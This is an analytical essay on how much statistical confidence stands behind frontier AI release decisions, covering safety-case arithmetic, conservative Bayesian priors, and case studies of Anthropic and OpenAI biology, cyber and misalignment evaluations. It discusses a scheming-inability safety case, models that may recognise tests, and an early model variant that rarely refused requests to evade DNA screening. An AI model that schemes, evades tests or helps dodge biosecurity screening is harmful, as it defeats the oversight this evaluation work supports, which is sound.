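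Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through a safety case for cyber misuse. Its main claim, that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, depends on two others: that the system would not help attackers with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. They divide each of these into narrower claims until evidence such as a test result can support each one directly. A battery of tests can support the narrowest claims, but other evidence has to show that the tests drew out the system's full abilities and that the list of hazards is complete.

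They examine an inability argument, which holds that the system cannot do the harm. A developer can also argue that controls would stop a capable system from doing it, or that the system is trustworthy. These arguments need different tests. Once a model can write exploits, earlier proof that it couldn't is no use, but tests of a monitoring system might still be useful.

Barrett and colleagues then tried to quantify their confidence in a small part of this case, with seven components that all had to hold. For 95% confidence overall, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. They calculated this both by adding up the doubts and by multiplying the confidences. The first method is the Bonferroni calculation again, with doubt in place of alpha. With forty components, each would need about 99.9%. They expected such levels to be very hard to reach, particularly for judgments about the future.

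Two separate arguments for the same claim can reduce doubt about it. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and they are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If the same mistake would defeat both, that chance can be as high as 10%. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) uses such limits, called Fréchet bounds, to calculate confidence when independence is in doubt. For AI, a second argument should therefore depend on something other than the model's behaviour in tests it can recognise.

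Reviewers have found large gaps in one published safety case, Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the ability to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that the company did not analyse how much confidence its claims needed. DeepMind acknowledged important unresolved doubts but expected the case to hold in the near future. The review argues that nobody can accept the remaining risk while such doubts stand. A later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), reports that the test tasks gave only weak support for the stronger claims that the model lacks the stealth and situational awareness that would matter in real use.

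Barrett and colleagues want people outside the company to look for such flaws. Limited access can restrict what they find. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review but did neither.

### Whether a number for confidence can be justified

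A full Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible harm rate, which nobody can specify with much authority. In conservative Bayesian inference, the developer states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with that belief. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses this approach for catastrophic failures, which are too rare to produce much data.

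Suppose a developer is 70% confident that a harm rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and assumes nothing else about it. In the worst case, the other 30% of the probability lies just above the threshold of 1 in 1,000, where an excessive rate is hardest to detect. Even then, after 2,995 trials without harm, the developer can be at least 97.2% confident that the rate is no higher than the threshold.

But if the developer initially believes only that the rate has a 70% chance of being at most 1 in 1,000, no number of clean trials is guaranteed to raise that 70%. The worst-case prior puts the 70% exactly at the threshold and the other 30% just above it, and no test can distinguish the two. So the gain in the first example comes partly from the developer's belief that a safe model's rate would be well below the limit, which an outsider could reasonably ask the developer to justify.

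No single prior is the most cautious for every purpose, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars. The prior that gives the lowest confidence that a system meets a threshold may not give the highest expected harm. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that, after a failure and a fix, keeping all the earlier results and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious than starting the count again.

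Some critics doubt that anyone should calculate confidence in a safety argument. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, Graydon and Holloway wrote that they knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters usually present an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer, instead of testing the method in an experiment or against past cases. Graydon and Holloway also found counterexamples to several methods.

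Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method avoids those counterexamples. Even so, they give priority to an argument's logic and whether it survives challenge, and use probabilities mainly to compare costs and to find where confidence is weakest. This limited use of probabilities is probably right for AI at present. The 4.1% floor in the earlier table depends entirely on an assumed 10% chance of a shared cause, and no published measurement comes close to establishing that figure. The calculation is still useful because it shows that reducing this chance helps more than tightening alpha, unless the chance is already negligible.

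Developers mostly state their confidence in words, and this wording can also change for reasons outside the test battery. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cyber tests. That change could mean the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

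## Checking a published release decision

A system card usually gives a verdict in words and a long list of scores. To find out whether an error limit stands behind the verdict, a reader can ask six questions in this order:

1. Which hazards and thresholds did the developer fix before testing?
2. Did the developer have to show that the model was safe, or did the model pass unless a test showed danger?
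3. How many independent trials did each test have, and what was its power?
4. How did the developer combine the results?
5. How many versions of the model did it test, and how often?
6. What did it do after a failed test?

The early questions affect the later ones. For example, power is undefined without a threshold, and it is hard to say what counts as a failure until the burden of proof is clear.

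In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, one of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new ones. The decision is a useful case because Anthropic describes the tests behind it in detail.

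| Question | Mythos 5.1 and CB-2 | What an error limit would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | CB-2 defined in words, with a numerical benchmark for each automated test | A stated link between the benchmarks and CB-2 |
| Burden of proof | High scores did not prevent clearance, because experts found weaknesses | A rule, fixed in advance, for which weaknesses are enough |
| Trials and power | Eight attempts per model in each condition of the automated CB-2 tests; no power figures | Enough trials for a stated power |
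| Combining results | Overall judgement; no correction for the number of tests | An all-pass rule or another explicit rule |
| Versions | Several snapshots, number not given; red-teaming mostly on an earlier variant | The number of versions and which results counted |
| After a failure | Extra safeguards, but no result that would have settled the verdict | Consequences fixed in advance |

### Seven scores and one verdict

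Anthropic ran five automated biology evaluations on Mythos 5.1. These produced seven scores with a benchmark for "notable" capability. The first four scores in the table relate to CB-1 and the last three to CB-2.

| Test | Benchmark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
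| Evading DNA synthesis screening | All five criteria met for all ten pathogens by at least one method | Met for one pathogen |
| RNA design | 75th percentile of 57 specialists | Above |
| RNA prediction | 75th percentile of 57 specialists | Above |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | Score of a standard protein model | Above |

Six of the seven scores reached the benchmark, including all three for CB-2. The screening test gave the only automated score that pointed away from danger, and Anthropic plans to retire that test because it doubts that the results indicate whether the designs would work.

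Anthropic kept some thresholds fixed when it could have moved them. For the RNA test, it now prefers two newer measures that distinguish better between recent models, but it still applies the benchmarks to the original measures. On the virus-shell test, it ran five conditions and set a benchmark for only one, much as a drug company names a primary endpoint.

The wording of CB-2 has changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new version requires the model to stand in for a world-leading specialist through the whole process. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face the new wording describes a higher level of ability, which makes a model easier to clear. The change came before Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic did not tailor it to that model's results,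 but a reader who compares CB-2 verdicts across 2026 may be comparing two different thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has sections on updated thresholds for novel weapons and the automation of AI research.

Changing a test can matter as much as changing a threshold. Anthropic updated its software for the virology questions with images so that newer models could use extended thinking. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old version, but Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 with the new one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and all four scores are far above the expert average. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to base a release decision on a small difference between the two models.

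OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) makes the first question easier to answer in one respect, because it puts the tests used to assess "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities under their own headings, separate from "additional informational assessments". A developer who fixes those lists before testing cannot later move a reassuring result onto the main list or a worrying one off it. The lists can be long. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biology and chemistry tests for a single model.

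### Which way the burden ran

For known weapons, Anthropic starts by assuming that Mythos 5.1 is dangerous. It finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model reaches CB-1, so it acts as if the model does and applies the matching protections.

For novel weapons, the burden of proof is harder to identify. Anthropic describes the RNA and virus-shell tests as early indicators, "necessary but insufficient" for the dangerous ability. A low score would therefore have been evidence of safety, but a high score doesn't settle whether the model has that ability. A developer who started from the null hypothesis of danger and looked only at these tests would not have cleared CB-2.

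Anthropic cleared the model on other evidence. Its experts found that the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented published findings and gave unhedged estimates that turned out to be guesses. The company considers a model with these weaknesses to fall short of CB-2. It admits some uncertainty and restricts access to advanced biology capabilities more tightly than it did for weaker models such as Opus 5.

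The burden of proof more clearly favoured release in a test of covert influence campaigns. A variant of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and its targets are simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but if Anthropic would have treated a low score as reassuring, the test could only count in favour of release.

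OpenAI did the opposite with cyberattacks. After failing to rule out critical capabilities in August, the company released GPT-6 Astra in September as its first model at the Critical level, according to OpenAI (2026). Before the release, OpenAI announced that it planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first. A developer can therefore release a model without ruling out a hazard, but safety then depends more on the safeguards, and the tests of those safeguards need their own error limits. The same now applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

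### What the numbers of trials could show

Anthropic gave each model eight attempts at the RNA test and eight in each condition of the virus-shell test. It shows the individual runs and gives 95% intervals for the virology questions and the screening test. The biology section has no figures for statistical power.

A reader can work out a rough figure. With eight runs per model, a one-sided comparison at 5% has 80% power only if the true averages differ by about 1.24 times the typical spread between runs:

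(1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/8) = 1.24

A smaller improvement would often go unnoticed, which matters because Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1's gains over earlier models "modest" and uses the comparison as part of its case.

The human benchmark is also uncertain, because the 75th percentile of 57 specialists could plausibly lie anywhere from about the 64th to the 86th percentile of the wider group they came from. This makes little difference for Mythos 5.1, because it also beat the 90th-percentile score on the prediction task, but it could change the result for a model that scores close to the benchmark.

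Expert red-teaming has smaller samples. Reviewers scored the model's usefulness from 0 to 4, where 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3 on the scale, and a third gave it 0. According to Anthropic, no expert has yet given any model a 4.

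That is the rating most relevant to CB-2. If three independent experts all stop short of it, the 95% upper bound on the share of such experts who would award it is

1 - 0.05^(1/3) = 63%

Ruling out a share of 10% would take 29 experts, none of whom gave a 4. The chemists' disagreement also suggests that the score may depend as much on how an expert uses the model as on the model itself.

Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, also ran a planning exercise in which biologists worked with specialists in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included experts in plant disease, and three had biologists from other fields. If the teams without plant disease experts did as well with the model as the teams that had them, that would suggest the model can replace scarce expertise.

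The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. With only five teams, the exercise could not have rejected the hypothesis of equal ability at the 5% level. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, a result that extreme would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose the top two teams from five. Failing to find a difference is a reason for concern here, and Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise.

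Later exercises were larger. Mowshowitz quotes results for Mythos 5.2 in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another thought the task would have been impossible in the time available without the model. For Mythos 5.1, seven of nine thought so. These are participants' opinions, and testing them would require a comparison group without the model.

### How Anthropic combined the evidence

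Anthropic considers its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for a decision about models of this class, and weighs them together with the red-teaming reports. This approach is neither an all-pass rule nor an any-success rule. It does not specify what the company would have concluded from different results, so nobody can calculate its chance of a false clearance.

Its *Risk Report* sets out the reasoning about misaligned models more formally, as eight main claims. One is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it. Two are that the alignment tests and experience with earlier models each make such misalignment unlikely. The other two are that the actual training processes and experiments with deliberately bad training each make it somewhat unlikely.

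As with other safety cases, the combined strength of the four arguments depends on whether one mistake could defeat them all. If, for illustration, "unlikely" means a 10% chance of error and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, the chance that all four fail is 0.09% if they are independent and could be as high as 10% if they are not. Experience with earlier models probably came in part from the same kinds of alignment test, so the true figure is likely well above 0.09%.

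The decision about AI research shows how much the rule matters when the evidence is close to a threshold. Anthropic's threshold applies if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. To judge the second condition, the company looks for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. It found none for Mythos 5.1, and in November it decided that the threshold did not apply to Mythos 5.2 either.

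Mowshowitz objects to that second decision. He writes that a few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially by up to 3. Anthropic clearly fails the test on this estimate if it has to show that the acceleration is below 2, but passes if a critic has to show that it is above 2. The upper figure may not be a formal confidence bound, and the estimate covers the company's research as a whole, not one model's contribution. Even so, it is hard to see how these numbers could rule out an acceleration above 2.

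For the first condition, Anthropic relies most on its own staff, who used Mythos 5.1 extensively before its release and did not find it close to replacing them. This evidence is more realistic than any benchmark and probably covers thousands of tasks. But no one tallied it, and it comes from employees of the company that wanted to release the model.

Readers can also choose the results they prefer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) highlights the best scores of any model so far on the automated behavioural audit. In the system card, Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5, without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests in agent settings at the lowest rate of the models compared. Both results can be true, but a customer who reads only the announcement sees a selection of successes with an unknown error rate.

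### Versions and outside tests

Anthropic gives two accounts of which version of Mythos 5.1 it tested. In its summary of the catastrophic-risk tests, it says all of them ran on the final snapshot, the version saved at the end of training. The biology section describes several snapshots, including an earlier "helpful-only" one that Anthropic trained without the usual refusals. Many of the red-teaming results and some of the automated CB-1 scores came from that earlier version, while the automated CB-2 tests ran on the final one.

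As with candidate models, a developer that tests several snapshots and may release whichever one passes needs to correct for multiple testing. If the developer instead counts the most dangerous result from any snapshot, extra snapshots only make clearance harder. Anthropic bases its determination on the release candidate and the trend across snapshots, which doesn't exactly match either rule.

Part of the evidence for safety behind the CB-2 verdict came from a variant that was probably worse at science than the released model. Anthropic saw the weaknesses it considered disqualifying largely in this helpful-only variant, and it suspects they are more pronounced there. It says that similar weaknesses are easy to see in the released model, but that the difference modestly lowers its confidence.

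Outside evaluators face the same problem with less access. METR based its judgement of Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot, and its observations date from September 23, nearly seven weeks before it published them. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days and used five tasks. It did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic accurately describes the external testing as consistent with its own determination about AI research, but a reader could easily take this to mean that METR had checked the threshold. In both cases, METR worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

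Comparisons between versions also form a chain. In July, Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5. In September, it described Mythos 5.1 as a modest improvement on Mythos 5, and three weeks later it found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz then saw another modest improvement in Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could guard against the gradual drift described earlier by publishing every new model's results next to those of the first model it cleared for CB-2.

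The tests also change over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a change log, and in the entry for September 22, less than three weeks after publication, the company noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions to an appendix. The card lists at least eight separate behavioural alignment tests, besides a forecast from simulated deployment and tests by two outside organisations. With that many tests, and more than one version of some, a dated log is almost the only way for an outsider to count the attempts.

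### A failure, a fix and a retest

GPT-6.2 Astra offers a rare public record of what happened after a bad result. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, tested the model for OpenAI before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates:

- October 26: SecureBio receives access.
- October 30: it delivers preliminary findings.
- November 6: it receives updated versions.
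- November 13: it delivers its final report.
- November 17: OpenAI releases the model.

In one of its tests, SecureBio asks the model for help evading the screening that DNA suppliers use. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and uses separate classifiers to check requests and responses. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, unlike earlier models. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. With the full production safeguards on, every variant refused every request.

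Whether the first result was a failure depends on what OpenAI had required. If the requirement was that users of the finished product could not get help, the system passed every time. But if each layer had to work alone, in case an attacker got past the classifiers, the early variant failed badly. A developer who writes down the requirement beforehand does not have to decide this after seeing the result.

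The retest is encouraging, but to interpret it, a reader needs to know how many requests it used and whether they were new. Even if a system passes all 100 of 100 independent requests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3%. Newness matters because of the problem with reused test items described earlier. Testing related requests on other topics would also help to show how far the fix extends.

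The episode also shows the value of testing each layer separately. SecureBio would have found nothing wrong if OpenAI had given it access only to the production system.

### Judgement or a fixed rule

Developers have moved towards judging overall risk. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the new version as relying less on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on an assessment of total risk.

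A statistician may underestimate the case for this. Automated tests miss general improvements in research ability, as Anthropic acknowledges, but they can also exaggerate what a model can do. Mythos 5.1 matched top specialists at designing RNA sequences, yet experts who spent hours with it found errors of scale and invented figures that would have ruined a real project. Under an all-pass rule based on the seven automated scores, the model would have counted as able to replace a world-leading specialist, though almost nobody who worked with it believed it could.

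Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these cards, calls the threshold decisions "a function of vibes". He thinks most of them turn out well, and he agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2. He objects that the numbers go up with each model and that nobody knows which number would have changed the verdict. He also doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

This seems right, and the problem can be fixed without giving up expert judgement. Before red-teaming begins, Anthropic could publicly commit to leaving CB-2 uncleared if even one expert gives a rating of 4.

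Such a rule would also have a measurable error rate. Suppose a model able to replace a world-leading specialist would get a 4 from 40% of experts. Three independent experts would all miss it 22% of the time (0.6^3), and six would all miss it about 5% of the time. The 40% is a guess, but before relying on the panel, a developer could estimate the real figure by having it rate advice from world-leading specialists without knowing who wrote it. If the panel gave those specialists a 4 only 10% of the time, the rule would miss a dangerous model more often than not, even with six experts.

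A fixed rule would sometimes be wrong in ways that an expert could see. The developer could keep the right to overrule it, provided it published the original result and the reason for overruling it. Readers could then count how often the developer overruled its rules, and whether it did so to allow or to block a release.

### What the official rules ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an all-pass rule. Developers who sign it agree to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, include safety margins, and go ahead with a model only if all its systemic risks are acceptable. Systemic risks are those that could affect society on a large scale. Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter also requires test results to be sound within the test setting, carry over to real use and be reproducible.

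The Code requires every risk to be acceptable, so the three-step proof from "When every test must pass" would apply if each judgement had a known chance of error. The Code does not specify that chance or how to control error over many tests. One company could clear each risk at an alpha of 1% and another at 25%, and both could describe their criteria as fixed in advance.

A developer could lower the threshold, as described earlier, so that the safety margin covers differences between the tests and real use. The developer should state this margin separately from the allowance for chance variation, because if the two were combined without explanation, readers could not tell whether either was large enough.

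Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its obligations under the Code and under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its thresholds, like OpenAI's, describe levels of capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework takes a similar approach, and its 2025 version adds early-warning tests with alert thresholds that should trigger before a model reaches a critical level. An early alert provides some safety margin, but the amount depends on the power of the test and on how quickly models improve between tests.

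NIST, the US standards agency, has worked on measurement instead. Its AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests, and AI 800-3 is the report by Keller and colleagues discussed earlier. Both help answer the checklist's third question, about trials and power, but neither sets an error limit for a release decision that rests on many tests.

In July 2026, the international network of government AI institutes published a testing guide that excludes the interpretation of results. A developer could follow the guide carefully and still wait until after seeing a score to decide what it means.
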